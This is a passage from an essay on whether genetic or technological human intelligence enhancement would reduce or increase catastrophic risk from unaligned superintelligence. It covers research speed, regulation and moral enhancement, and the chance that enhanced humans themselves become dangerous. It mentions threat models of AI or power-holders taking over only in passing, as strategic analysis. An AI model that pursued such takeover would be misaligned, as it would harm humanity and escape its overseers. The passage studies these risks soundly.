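Readers of Yudkowsky's essay also objected that research is such a small part of the economy that general growth may be a poor guide to its speed. A cold war between the United States and China, for example, would slow growth but speed up military research. A stagnant society might also become more bitter and less willing to cooperate on safety. One reader thought the argument relied on so many separate claims that they had less than a 1 per cent chance of all being true. Yudkowsky replied that almost anything looks improbable when broken into enough steps. He said the debate had made him question his conclusion but not yet reject it.

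Another reader argued that if genetic engineering soon produced a generation of brilliant children, slower economic growth would make it more likely that they grew up before anyone built advanced AI. Muehlhauser worried that enhancement would speed up growth, but on this view someone could consistently want both enhancement and a slower economy in the meantime.

The effect of a general speed-up also depends on which years it removes. A commenter replying to Soares under *A note about differential technological development* gives most weight to the period between when people understand roughly how to build human-level AI and when strong superintelligence arrives. The commenter guesses that each doubling of this period might improve humanity's prospects by about 0.5 to 1 per cent. If halving it did equal harm, enhancement that made everything twice as fast would worsen those prospects by about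 the same amount. Better alignment research could outweigh this modest loss. Soares's example implies a much greater loss, because a delay of even one year in the sequence can be decisive.

### Where the extra brainpower would go

Benson-Tilsen divides AI research into two broad types. Large-scale training, which he calls "Red", applies far more computing power to ideas that already work. Exploratory research, which he calls "Blue", looks for new ideas about how minds could work, and often needs only an ordinary computer. In *HIA and X-risk part 2* he suggests that large-scale training is more likely to set off an intelligence explosion at any given time, while exploratory research does more to bring AI closer in the long run.

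Enhancement would probably give exploratory research a larger direct boost than large-scale training, because exploratory research is limited more by the difficulty of its ideas than by a lack of money. Small groups that now work separately might also find it easier to combine their results. Large-scale training would gain indirectly, because wealthy companies could recruit enhanced people and each commercial success would attract more investment. Benson-Tilsen points out that talented people already join these companies despite common warnings about AI. Enhanced children who grow up knowing about both the warnings and the salaries might do the same.

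He also fears that the new talent would help alignment less than it would help capabilities research. An engineer who tries a new training method can soon see whether it works, and can often combine it with other people's improvements. But many of the hardest alignment problems may appear only in AI that doesn't exist yet. Progress in alignment often means learning why an approach can't work, which doesn't immediately suggest one that can.

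This makes the work hard to divide. Benson-Tilsen compares it with P versus NP, the open question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Mathematicians have proved that whole families of methods can't settle it, and a newcomer who doesn't know this will probably waste time on one of those methods. A thousand newcomers would mostly repeat one another's mistakes. He concludes that adding fairly clever people helps capabilities research, whereas alignment benefits mainly from exceptionally clever people. He thinks alignment also relies more on patience, wisdom and other qualities that IQ tests measure poorly.

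Because IQ scores follow a bell curve, even a uniform gain would increase the number of exceptional people by a larger factor than the number of fairly clever ones. If everyone gained 15 IQ points, people above 130 on today's scale would become about seven times as common, and people above 160 about 43 times. That favours alignment if Benson-Tilsen is right about what alignment needs, although exceptional people could also choose to work on AI's capabilities.

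Alignment is a much smaller field than capabilities research, so it would need only a small share of the new researchers to grow faster. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 50,000 people work on AI capabilities and 1,000 on alignment, about 2 per cent of the total. If 1,000 enhanced researchers appear and 5 per cent of them choose alignment, that field grows by 5 per cent and capabilities research by 1.9 per cent. Enhancement shifts the workforce towards alignment if enhanced researchers choose it more often than today's researchers do. Funders of alignment research could make it a more common choice by offering more jobs and better salaries, and they wouldn't have to wait for enhanced children to grow up.

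By contrast, Benson-Tilsen argues in *HIA and X-risk part 1* that good outcomes take more understanding than bad ones, and he applies this to AI. People can build a destructive AI without knowing how to build a beneficial one, so he expects extra brainpower to help AI safety more than AI development.

That shows why alignment might take 25 years when AI takes 20, but not that alignment would gain more from enhancement, since greater intelligence doesn't necessarily help more with harder problems. His argument about the number of attempts is more useful here. Developers can fail to build powerful AI many times and learn from each failure. But if the first powerful AI is unaligned and kills everyone, nobody can learn from that failure. Safety therefore has to depend more on working things out in advance, which greater intelligence should help with. The argument is weaker if AI improves gradually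 and people can learn from failures they survive.

Enhancement might also reduce the demand for AI. People want powerful AI partly because they hope it will cure diseases and create wealth. Benson-Tilsen suggests that if millions of human geniuses were already doing this, gambling on AI would look less attractive and be harder to defend in public. But the benefits would have to become obvious before powerful AI arrived. Even then, a company might want AI for other reasons, such as beating a competitor.

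### Why regulation might fall behind

In the model, cleverer researchers don't make regulation arrive any sooner. Benson-Tilsen gives several reasons to think this assumption is close to the truth. People already know how to explain the dangers of AI, but explaining them to thousands of officials takes a lot of ordinary work. Politicians have other crises to handle. They need time to think about an unfamiliar threat and then to negotiate, and most were born too early to benefit from genetic enhancement. Companies that oppose regulation might also hire enhanced lobbyists.

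A small change in relative speed could also have a large effect. Benson-Tilsen compares the problem with tax evasion and film piracy, where people who evade the rules may become able to outpace those who enforce them. In the invented example, regulation succeeds with two years to spare, so a modest speed-up in AI research would make it fail. If regulation needed only 5 years, it would succeed even if AI research went twice as fast, because AI would still take 10 years.

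The type of research that enhancement speeds up also matters. Governments can detect large-scale training because it needs huge numbers of chips and a lot of electricity, though the companies involved have the money to lobby against new laws. Exploratory research is much harder to find, or even to define in a law. If enhancement mainly speeds up exploratory research, a limit on data centres might work at first and then fail once someone discovers how to build dangerous AI with less computing power. Regulation would then have to keep improving after it took effect, which the model doesn't include.

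Enhancement might also delay regulation. Benson-Tilsen worries that a bitter dispute over enhancement could use up the attention politicians would otherwise give to AI, or make it harder for countries to agree on a treaty. In the model, a delay of just over two years would let AI arrive first even if nobody's research went faster.

### When AI systems do the research

In the model so far, people do most of the thinking. But developers already use AI systems to write code and help run experiments, and the more of this work the systems do, the less human intelligence limits the pace of research. Grace (2026), in *AI*, writes that until recently useful thinking came almost entirely from human brains, so the supply grew slowly. According to *The next decades will plausibly be completely insane*, a summary of a report by the research group Forethought, the number of AI models that people can run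 is growing 25-fold a year, about 500 times as fast as the number of human researchers.

The effect of enhancement would then depend on whether AI could replace human researchers completely. If AI systems do nine-tenths of the work and could do the rest equally well, doubling the human researchers' output adds only a tenth to the total. In the model, dangerous AI would then arrive after about 18.2 years, still slightly later than regulation. But if people have to choose the experiments and check the results, and this takes half the time, doubling their speed makes research a third faster, and dangerous AI arrives after 15 years. Enhanced people could therefore remain important even if they did a small part of the work, as long as the research could not proceed without them.

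More AI workers wouldn't speed up research in proportion to their number. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that two teams with the same idea produce little more than one, so the benefit depends on how well people can divide the research into different useful tasks. Some experiments also have to wait for the results of earlier ones.

A common model makes the speed of research proportional to the number of workers raised to a power, λ, between 0 and 1. The lower λ is, the less extra workers help. If λ were 0.7 for capabilities research and 0.4 for alignment, 25 times as many workers would make capabilities research about 9.5 times as fast and alignment research only about 3.6 times as fast. These values are guesses chosen to match Benson-Tilsen's worry, but they illustrate how automation could put alignment further behind even without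 human enhancement.

Automation might also favour work that is easy to check. An AI system can try thousands of changes to a program and keep those that make it run faster. It can just as easily produce thousands of arguments that a new AI is safe, but someone has to judge whether they are right. If people can't safely leave that judgement to AI, a few exceptionally able researchers could contribute disproportionately to alignment, provided they are old enough to work by then.

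## Whether intelligence brings better judgement about dangerous technology

Someone clever enough to build a dangerous AI might also be clever enough to see the danger and stop. If enhancement reliably made people do this, it could reduce the risk even while speeding up research. But people can cause a catastrophe deliberately, by mistake, or because they stand to gain too much to stop, and greater intelligence may not help equally in all three cases.

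### Putting mass destruction within more people's reach

In 2008 the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that cognitive enhancement would endanger humanity unless people also became morally better. Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, quotes their five claims, which are roughly these:

1. Causing great harm is much easier than doing an equal amount of good.
2. Scientific progress, which cognitive enhancement would speed up, lets ever smaller groups harm millions of people.
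3. In a population of billions, at least a few people will want to do so.
4. Nobody can yet make people moral enough to prevent this, and nobody is likely to manage it soon.
5. Scientific progress is therefore in one respect for the worse, and cognitive enhancement adds to the problem until effective moral enhancement exists.

A simple calculation shows how the second and third claims work together. Suppose N people are able to cause a catastrophe and each has a small, independent chance, p, of doing it. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which gives these results:

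| People able to do it | p = 1 in 1 million | p = 1 in 2 million | p = 1 in 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.01% |
| 170,000 | 16% | 8% | 0.2% |
| 1 million | 63% | 39% | 1% |
| 10 million | over 99.9% | 99% | 10% |

Suppose only people with an IQ above 145 could build some weapon, and 10,000 of them had the training. A 15-point gain for everyone would make such people about 17 times as common, moving the world from the first row to the second. Moral enhancement would have to be very thorough to compensate. With a million capable people, halving p would still leave a 39 per cent chance of disaster, and reducing that chance to 1 per cent would require cutting p by 99 per cent.

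Harris calls the first claim absurd and points to Jasper Schuringa, a passenger who in 2009 overpowered a man trying to blow up an airliner with 290 people on board. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011), Persson and Savulescu reply that such a rescue is possible only when a threat already exists. Most drivers could kill several people on any day by steering into a crowd, but few ever get the chance to save that many. This seems right about deliberate killing, but it doesn't show that science helps attackers more than defenders overall, because one vaccine can protect people for generations.

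Persson and Savulescu include AI among the dangerous technologies, but even a well-meaning developer could create an unfriendly superintelligence by being wrong about alignment. Slate draws a similar distinction between terror and error. Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, was already a Harvard-educated mathematician, so more intelligence wouldn't have made him harmless. But people with higher IQs tend to have fewer accidents and live longer, perhaps because they make fewer mistakes, so enhancement might reduce accidental catastrophes. That evidence is indirect, and staying healthy is a much more familiar problem than controlling a new kind of mind.

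### Science as protection

Persson and Savulescu compared scientific progress to a lottery with a 1 per cent chance of losing everything and a 2 per cent chance of a small gain, and thought that entering it would be almost crazy. Fenton, in *The perils of failing to enhance*, objects that the gains look small only to people who are already comfortable. For someone with an untreatable disease or a failing crop, they could be enormous. *Risk, Russian-roulette and lotteries* argues that the comparison confuses risk with uncertainty, because a lottery has known odds and nobody knows the odds of a catastrophe caused by enhancement.

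Fenton mainly argues that refusing to enhance people could also destroy humanity. Her example is climate change, which she thinks we will almost certainly fail to solve without enhanced scientists, economists and politicians. That is too strong, since much of the necessary technology already exists and many of the obstacles are political. But her general point is sound, because if unenhanced people are going to build dangerous AI anyway, leaving their intelligence as it is won't keep them safe.

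She also sees a dilemma in the original argument, because the biology needed to make people more moral would come from the same scientific progress that Persson and Savulescu fear. Gordon and Ragonese similarly argue in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* that putting moral enhancement first could threaten its own development.

In 2011, Persson and Savulescu denied wanting to put cognitive enhancement on hold. They favoured pursuing it alongside moral enhancement and directing some of the faster research towards morality. They also conceded that finding a method of moral enhancement might take too long. This position is more defensible than insisting that moral enhancement come first, but it leaves a period in which people are more intelligent but behave no better.

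The historical record is more encouraging than Persson and Savulescu suggest. In *Too Smart for Our Own Good*, an article on the Oxford Martin School's website, Ronald Bailey of *Reason* magazine notes that England's yearly murder rate fell from 24 per 100,000 people in 1300 to 0.6. Persson and Savulescu accept that violence has declined but worry that a single outbreak could now kill everyone. In the calculation above, a fortyfold fall in p would offset only a fortyfold rise in the number of people able to cause a catastrophe.

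### The trouble with moral enhancement

In *Moral Enhancement*, Douglas (2008) defines a moral enhancement as one that can be expected to give a person morally better motives. Persson and Savulescu would strengthen altruism and the sense of justice. They think these evolved for life in small groups, where people could harm only their neighbours. *Towards a systematic evaluation of moral bioenhancement* gives nepotism, xenophobia and a lack of concern for future people as examples of how poorly these dispositions suit modern life.

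Harris fears that moral enhancement would threaten freedom, because he sees no virtue in doing good if one can't do otherwise. Persson and Savulescu answer that a morally enhanced person would act for the same reasons as a naturally kind person, and we don't usually think that kind people lack freedom. Harris's worry that enhancement would be imprecise is harder to answer. A drug that reduced hostility towards other races might also reduce anger at torturers, and he thinks morality needs that anger.

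People also disagree about what counts as an improvement. Sparrow, in *Better Living Through Chemistry?*, argues that the term "moral enhancement" assumes a contested account of what acting morally is. He adds that if a drug counts as a moral enhancement just because it makes people behave in ways we like, alcohol and ecstasy can count too.

Bailey reports that Persson and Savulescu pointed to the hormone oxytocin, which seemed to increase trust, but a large replication published in 2020 found no overall effect. Even if oxytocin did increase trust, that wouldn't obviously make AI safer, because an overly trusting regulator might believe a careless developer.

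Persson and Savulescu said in 2008 that moral enhancement should be compulsory if it is safe and effective. Even if it were compulsory, the people most likely to cause a catastrophe deliberately would have the strongest reason to avoid it. If they were one person in a million, a programme that reached 99.9 per cent of the population could still miss them all.

Harris would rely on education and cognitive enhancement instead. He argues that prejudice rests largely on false beliefs, which better reasoning can correct. Persson and Savulescu reply that people often know what is right and don't do it. Similarly, an AI developer might understand that a project is reckless and still work on it for the salary or the fame.

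### How far IQ and judgement come apart

In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen takes seriously the possibility that enhancement would make people more capable but no wiser. He compares this to giving a three-year-old an adult's strength without an adult's self-control, which would be dangerous. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, he suggests a partial answer, that judgement and wisdom are difficult cognitive tasks too, so more brainpower should improve them. Psychologists have found evidence for both views.

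The psychologist Keith Stanovich separates intelligence from rationality, by which he means fitting beliefs to the evidence and choosing actions that serve one's goals. A common failure of rationality is the framing effect, in which the wording of a choice changes people's answers. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a classic example. Experimenters asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600. When told that a programme would save 200 people for certain, 72 per cent preferred it to a gamble with the same average result. When told instead that 400 people would die under the programme, only 22 per cent preferred it.

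In 2008 Stanovich and his colleague Richard West reported a series of studies comparing university students with higher and lower SAT scores. The higher scorers were about as prone as the others to framing effects and to many other biases, including "myside bias", the habit of judging evidence in favour of one's own side. In a related experiment, American students read about a car that was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill the people in another vehicle. About 78 per cent wanted to ban the car from American roads when it was German, but only about 51 per cent thought Germany should ban it when it was American. This difference was just as large among students with higher SAT scores.

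Students at one university have a narrower range of ability than the public, which makes any effect of intelligence harder to detect. Higher scorers also did better on some problems, such as judging an argument by its logic when its conclusion was hard to believe. In 2016 Stanovich, West and Maggie Toplak published a broad test of rational thinking, and scores on it correlated at about 0.7 with cognitive ability. If that link were causal, a gain of 30 IQ points would raise an average person's rationality by about 1.4 standard deviations. So intelligence seems to improve many parts of rationality, but myside bias may be an exception.

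The biases have mostly replicated. A project across 36 laboratories reproduced the framing effect at about half its original strength, but didn't test whether clever people are less susceptible to it.

Dan Kahan and colleagues reported a more worrying result in 2013. They divided 1,111 American adults into groups and gave some of them a table of invented results from a trial of a rash cream. The rash improved in 223 of the people who used the cream and worsened in 75. Among those who didn't use it, 107 improved and 21 got worse. Users did worse overall, since 75 per cent of them improved compared with 84 per cent of the others, but the cream looks effective because 223 is the largest number. People who were better with numbers were more likely to notice that users had done worse.

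Other participants saw the same figures presented as evidence about whether banning concealed handguns reduced crime. They were more likely to get the right answer when it suited their politics, by about 45 percentage points among the most numerate and 25 points among the least. Kahan attributes this to numerate people checking the figures carefully only when the obvious answer displeased them.

Later work has cast doubt on the difference between the two groups. A preregistered replication in 2021 didn't reproduce it. In 2023 Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large sample of Americans. Numerical ability now seems unlikely to make this bias much worse, but it doesn't seem to remove it either.

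Whether a technology becomes a partisan issue may matter more than intelligence. In 2017 Caitlin Drummond and Baruch Fischhoff found that Americans with more education and scientific knowledge were more divided along political lines over climate change, but found little such division over nanotechnology or genetically modified food. If AI risk becomes a partisan issue, enhancement may do little to help people agree. These findings are less informative about AI developers, whose strongest motives may be professional or financial.

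### Knowing when a solution works

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares hope that much greater intelligence would remove these weaknesses. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare today's alignment researchers to alchemists, who could feel sure they had found the way to make gold and be completely wrong. They think people one or two steps beyond Albert Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann might recognise their own errors well enough that their solutions would work when they expected them to.

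Good judgement about dangerous technology requires far more than having good ideas. Suppose one in 100 proposed solutions to AI alignment works. A researcher endorses 90 per cent of the proposals that work and, by mistake, 10 per cent of those that don't. Out of 1,000 proposals, the researcher endorses nine that work and 99 that don't, so an endorsed proposal has only an 8 per cent chance of working. Endorsing every proposal that works would raise that chance to just 9 per cent. For it to reach 90 per cent, the researcher could endorse only about one in 1,000 of the proposals that don't work.

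The ability to reject bad ideas, including one's own, therefore matters most here. Stanovich and West's results are discouraging because myside bias hardly varied with cognitive ability. Yudkowsky and Soares could correctly answer that those experiments included nobody as intelligent as von Neumann, let alone anyone more intelligent, but that also means nobody has tested their claim.

Their best example is Einstein, who worked out general relativity from very little evidence, long before satellite clocks confirmed it. But he spent much of his later life on a unified theory of physics that never worked. Isaac Newton, perhaps the cleverest person of his century, spent years on alchemy. Around 1950 von Neumann favoured a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union, and few people now think that would have been wise. Great thinkers can judge some problems very well and others poorly, and they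 don't always know the difference.

Review by other people could make these judgements somewhat more reliable. If three reviewers with the error rates above all had to approve a proposal, and their mistakes were independent, an approved proposal would have an 88 per cent chance of working. But people with the same training and social circle tend to make the same mistakes. Benson-Tilsen worries that the first enhanced people might form a close community, check one another's flaws less and persuade everyone else to trust them.

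Yudkowsky and Soares think enhanced researchers might need years or decades, and that governments would have to stop AI companies first. Their hope is therefore a much stronger reason for enhancement after a pause in AI development than for enhancement without one.

### Clever people who carry on

Benson-Tilsen hopes only that smarter AI developers would realise what they were building. He compares this to the start of a pandemic, when someone who has understood exponential growth since childhood can look at the first thousand cases and know at once to be afraid. He accepts that clever people deceive themselves, but thinks this becomes harder as a danger becomes more concrete. Few people convince themselves that they can fly and jump off a roof, and a better understanding of AI might make its dangers feel as real as the danger of falling.

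He also expects social pressure to help. A developer can now dismiss critics as people who don't understand the technology, but that would be harder if most of the world's smartest and best-informed people called it extremely dangerous.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist known for early work on digital money, objects that the world already has millions of very clever people and almost none of them work on AI risk. He first put the number of people with an IQ above 145 at 11 million, but estimates he later had AI systems make from national data came to about 6 or 7 million. Ten years ago, they might simply not have thought about AI, but Dai thinks this is no longer a good excuse. He infers that intelligence does surprisingly little for what he calls strategic competence, roughly the ability to see which problems matter most and respond sensibly. If so, enhancement could create harder strategic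 problems without making people much better at handling them.

The claim that almost no very clever people work on alignment is weaker evidence than it sounds. If 1,000 people worked on alignment and 300 of them had an IQ above 145, then one in 20,000 of the 6 million people at that level would do this work, compared with one in 8 million of the whole population. Very clever people would be 400 times as likely as average to work on alignment. But they would also be much more common than average in AI companies and in physics, because all these jobs require technical ability. Their higher rate in alignment could therefore reflect good judgement, suitability for the job, or both.

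Many of those millions may also have thought about AI risk and disagreed with Dai, or decided that they could do more good elsewhere. His objection assumes that people with good judgement would share his priorities. The objection is most troubling for people who believe the danger is severe and obvious, because they have to explain why so few clever people act as though it were.

In 2013, Muehlhauser raised a related doubt about whether philosophical skill keeps rising with IQ above about 140. Studies that followed children from the top 1 per cent in mathematics found that the highest scorers among them later earned more doctorates and patents than the rest, so ability still matters at that level. But patents measure invention, and no comparable study has measured whether the same people become better at philosophy or at judging when to hold back.

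In 1939 Leo Szilard saw that nuclear fission might lead to a bomb and asked other physicists to keep their results secret. Some were willing, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published anyway. Later, Joseph Rotblat left the American bomb project when he learned that Germany wasn't building a bomb, and historians usually describe him as the only scientist to leave for reasons of conscience. Everyone involved was intelligent, but Szilard's plan failed because it needed everyone's agreement, and most of Rotblat's colleagues had reasons to finish what they had started.

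### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord designed the reversal test to expose status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are. Applying it here means considering whether less intelligence would make people safer, if more could be dangerous. As an example of the bias, they cite a survey of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with a much more reliable supply than the other. About 60 per cent of each group chose the combination of price and reliability they already had, and only about 6 per cent chose the other group's.

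The test applies to anyone who thinks that both raising and lowering some quantity would be bad. It would be a coincidence if the present level were the best, so that person should explain why it is. If they don't, we have reason to suspect bias.

Benson-Tilsen's use of the test assumes that lower intelligence wouldn't make humanity safer, but someone who fears AI above all might disagree. If everyone's IQ fell by 15 points, people with IQs above 145 on today's scale would become about 43 times rarer, and superintelligence would probably take much longer to build. Someone who concludes that lower intelligence would be safer isn't claiming that today's level is the safest, so the test doesn't apply to them. They would still have to consider whether a less intelligent population would manage nuclear weapons and pandemics as well as today's does.

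The danger might also be greatest at a middle level of intelligence, where people can build a superintelligence but can't control it. If humanity is approaching that level, a small increase in intelligence would be harmful, even though a very large one might be safest. Yudkowsky and Soares's hope for people more intelligent than von Neumann would be consistent with this. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that the reversal test gives a less definite answer about very large changes. Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that the test is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord recognise, and that they overlooked a way for opponents of enhancement to meet the burden of proof.

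If today's level is safest, one reason may be that institutions have adapted to people as they are, which is the objection in Benson-Tilsen's second essay. Society knows roughly how to teach values to people of ordinary ability, notice when they lie and punish them when they break the law. It might be worse at all of this with people far cleverer than any before them. Whatever ability it has to control dangerous technology could then weaken just as more people became able to build it.

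Bostrom and Ord treat a version of this objection as one about transition costs. They reply that such costs occur only once, whereas the benefits of greater intelligence are permanent. This reply works for costs such as rewriting school courses or tax rules, but if the transition led to extinction, nobody would be left to enjoy the benefits.

Bostrom and Ord add a "double reversal test" to deal with transition costs. In this thought experiment, a poison in the water supply causes mild brain damage, and people take a gene therapy that raises their intelligence just enough to make up for it. Years later the poison begins to disappear, so people will gradually become cleverer than they were at the start unless someone puts the poison back. Almost nobody would want to do that, so they conclude that enhancement would have been good even without the poison.

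The story makes a gradual increase in intelligence seem harmless, but it includes no dangerous technology that cleverer people might build sooner, and it gives institutions time to adjust. As a partial real-life parallel, Bailey reports that Americans' IQ scores rose by about 22 points between 1932 and 2002 and their institutions survived. But psychologists doubt that general intelligence rose by nearly that much, and people invented nuclear weapons during the same period. Embryo selection would also take decades to have its full effect, so the concern that institutions won't have time to adapt applies less to it than to brain emulation, which could produce large numbers of very fast thinkers before any laws had changed.

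## Whether enhanced humans could become the danger themselves

Under the fourth step of the argument, enhanced people could become the superintelligence themselves, alone or as a group, without building an AI. To count as an unfriendly superintelligence, they would have to be more intelligent than a genius and lack ordinary human kindness.

Enhancement methods differ in how far they depart from an ordinary brain. A child from a selected embryo has a natural human brain. Heavy gene editing could produce combinations of genes that nobody has had before. An implant adds a machine to the brain, and an emulation replaces the brain with software.

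### Children with ordinary brains

On the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humans come "pre-aligned". Enhanced people would have the same brain architecture and emotions as everyone else, and the smartest people alive share the basic concern for others that most people have. An AI could say the same friendly things as a person but have very different motives.

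Yudkowsky explained the claim's biological basis in his 2008 chapter on AI and global risk. Suppose a complex trait needs ten genes to work, and half the population carries each gene. If people inherit the genes independently, only one person in 1,024 has all ten, so the trait would almost never work and natural selection couldn't build it up. Complex mental machinery must therefore be nearly universal in a species that reproduces sexually. People differ in how easily they feel pity, but almost everyone can feel it. Yudkowsky pictures all humans in one tiny corner of the space of possible minds, while AIs could be almost anywhere in it.

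Embryo selection can't take a child out of that corner, because it only chooses among children the parents could have had anyway. It could still make some feelings stronger or weaker. Suppose that genes for higher intelligence slightly reduce empathy, with a genetic correlation of −0.1, and that both traits are equally heritable. This figure is invented, and the true correlation could be zero or positive. A gain of 30 IQ points would then lower average empathy by 0.2 standard deviations, and about 1.7 per cent of people would have as little empathy as today's least empathetic 1 per cent. That increase would matter if those people were also very clever, but the great majority would care about others much as people do now.

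Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim that enhanced humans are guaranteed to have good values, but they expect the problems to be manageable if the people chosen are visibly altruistic to begin with, their intelligence rises slowly, and they work in a well-designed institution with the right incentives. They also want only enough enhancement for researchers to work out how to build a safe superintelligence. These researchers wouldn't have to stay sane while their minds grew millions of times larger. Even so, Yudkowsky and Soares think it is reasonable to worry that such a group might seize power.

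Embryo selection easily meets the slowness condition, since the children take about 25 years to grow up. Altruism is harder to ensure, because nobody can observe it in an embryo, and a programme could choose only the parents. Benson-Tilsen, in *HIA and X-risk part 2*, thinks that reserving enhancement for morally good people would be largely infeasible and ethically fraught, so he assumes that anyone can have it. If he is right, the safeguard that Yudkowsky and Soares put first would work only for a small research team, and people outside the team would use the same technology.

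### What cleverness would add to a tyrant

In his 1993 essay, Vinge trusted human values less. He thought amplifying the intelligence of individuals would create "a rather sinister elite", because evolution has left people inclined to "regard competition in a deadly light". He suggested that a mind built from scratch might be much more benign. In *The Technological Singularity* (2010), his notes for a later talk, he repeated that a sudden, extreme increase in human intelligence wouldn't be especially safe, but added that a gradual increase was possible.

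Yudkowsky's argument about shared machinery supports Vinge here, since if nearly everyone can feel pity, they can also feel rage and the wish to dominate. Vinge's hope for artificial minds is weaker, because a mind built from scratch might not be competitive, but it wouldn't be compassionate either unless somebody knew how to make it so.

People can become tyrants without any enhancement. At Nuremberg in 1945, the American psychologist Gustave Gilbert gave the leading Nazi defendants an IQ test. Their scores ranged from 106 to 143, and Hermann Göring scored 138. These scores don't show that intelligence makes people crueller, since men who rise to high office are likely to be intelligent anyway. But it seems very unlikely that raising Göring's IQ by another 30 points would have made him harmless.

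Extra intelligence would help a tyrant plan, persuade and judge whom to trust. It would do less to remove the two main limits on tyrants, their need for other people and their mortality. Every dictator, even one with an IQ of 180, depends on soldiers and officials who can desert, go on strike or stage a coup. Technology could reduce this dependence by letting one person do the work of many. Yudkowsky's first question about an evil enhanced human is whether they would be creative enough to build their own self-improving AI. If so, most of the danger would come from the AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper on the challenges of very fast technological progress, lists a takeover by whoever controls superintelligence as a separate risk from a takeover by AI.

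A group of enhanced people seems more likely to gain power than a lone tyrant, and it could do harm without meaning to. Benson-Tilsen's worry about a close community of the first enhanced people applies here, because its members would tend to make the same mistakes. In the earlier example, an alignment proposal approved by three independent reviewers had an 88 per cent chance of working. If the three shared one judgement in half of cases, that chance would fall to about 14 per cent. The community might also crowd into one field, such as AI research.

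Overconfidence could make this worse. Someone who consistently wins arguments has good evidence of being cleverer than the people around them, and could easily mistake this for evidence that they are clever enough to control a superintelligence.

Early users might also be unusually willing to ignore norms. If one person in 20 is reckless, and reckless people are ten times as likely as others to use enhancement while most people still disapprove of it, about a third of early users would be reckless. The proportion would fall as enhancement spread, returning to one in 20 if everyone used it. When the users are parents, their children may inherit some of their recklessness or grow up under pressure to serve their parents' cause. Benson-Tilsen sees a similar problem with governments, because one that defies international pressure against enhancement may also defy rules on AI.

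Persecution could make otherwise harmless enhanced people dangerous. The public knows He Jiankui's edited twins only by pseudonyms, which suggests how much attention such children might attract. Benson-Tilsen fears that enhanced people who faced hostility might become antisocial, selfish or nihilistic. People without enhancements, meanwhile, might stop believing they had any say in the future and give up pressing for rules on AI. A law that restricted the clinics but protected the children, who had no part in the decision, would reduce this danger.

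### Altering the brain's design

In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky is more cautious about going beyond the normal human range. He argues that the parts of the brain have adapted to one another within narrow limits, and that natural selection never prepared them for upgrades. Even a small change in the balance of neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between brain cells, can trigger schizophrenia. He thinks the danger of insanity grows as someone moves further from the natural design. By this reasoning, raising an average person to an IQ of 140, which many people already have, is less risky than raising a Nobel laureate above any human who has ever lived.

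Some medical evidence suggests that physical changes can alter what people want as well as how well they think. Some people with Parkinson's disease begin to gamble compulsively after taking drugs that imitate dopamine, and the urge often fades when they stop taking the drugs. People with Williams syndrome, who lack about 25 genes on one copy of chromosome 7, are typically very sociable and as children show little fear of strangers. They also find shapes and numbers difficult.

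Many small risks could add up in a heavily edited embryo. A gain of 30 IQ points might take 90 edits, as in the earlier example. If each edit had a 0.5 per cent chance of damaging the child's temperament, the chance of at least one such effect would be 36 per cent. If the risk per edit were 0.1 per cent, that chance would be 9 per cent. These figures assume that the edits are independent. Later edits might be riskier, because earlier ones could have used up some of the brain's tolerance for change.

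The brain may tolerate more change than Yudkowsky suggests. Gene editing would mostly copy variants that healthy people already carry, and some people recover remarkably well from brain injuries. But no one has carried all the favourable variants at once. Repeated embryo selection would eventually raise the same problem, because enough rounds would also produce combinations far outside human experience.

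Most of these failures would leave the edited person needing help, because brain damage usually makes people less capable. An edited person would threaten humanity only if their reasoning improved, their concern for others faded, and they kept enough self-control to hide it. That is possible, but it is only a small part of what could go wrong. Laboratories could also stop after the first few cases, unless competition had led them to treat thousands of embryos before the oldest children grew up.

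### Value drift and implants

Value drift is a greater concern for adults who can repeatedly modify their own minds, through implants or emulation, than for edited children, who have no earlier goals to abandon. The main protection for these adults is that people generally want to keep the values they have, but this works only against changes they can foresee. Yudkowsky, for example, writes that he would not knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he now prefers that people not die.

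Chip designers can use formal proof to check that the finished chip will do what they intend. Yudkowsky thinks an AI might someday verify changes to its own code in a similar way and so keep its goals stable. Nobody can do this for a brain, whose goals aren't written down anywhere an engineer could inspect.

Upgrading in small steps adds to the difficulty, because each new version of a person judges the next upgrade by its own standards. If every upgrade kept 95 per cent of someone's values, 20 upgrades would keep only about 36 per cent. Values can't really be measured this way, but a series of acceptable changes could still end in a mind the original person would have found horrifying. People's values also change naturally between 20 and 60, often for the better. But friends and relatives can object if someone becomes cruel, while a person who upgraded quickly might leave behind everyone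 able to object. It would be safer to have unmodified people compare each version with the original.

A person with an implant might still act on human values if the living brain chose the goals. Vinge's 2010 notes paraphrase the writer David Brin, who imagines the computer as an extra layer of cortex that supplies processing power while the organic part supplies desires and aims. This is plausible when the machine does a narrow job, such as arithmetic, but less so when it also works out the options and predicts their consequences. The brain could then make every decision and still not be in control, because its choices would depend on the information the machine supplied.

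*Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that if electronics could make someone clever enough to help control a superintelligence, the electronics could be a superintelligence without the person. This isn't always true, since a component can be useful without being a complete mind. But if electronics made a person's abilities vastly superhuman, the machine would probably be doing most of the thinking. The person would then be safe only if someone had already aligned the machine.

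Implants could also change the people themselves. *Technology will destroy human nature* describes hypothetical technology that joins large groups of people into a single stream of consciousness and lets anyone reprogram their desires. Yudkowsky and Soares's case for pre-alignment depends on enhanced people keeping the same architecture and emotions as the rest of us, so it doesn't cover minds like these.

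### Emulations that can be copied

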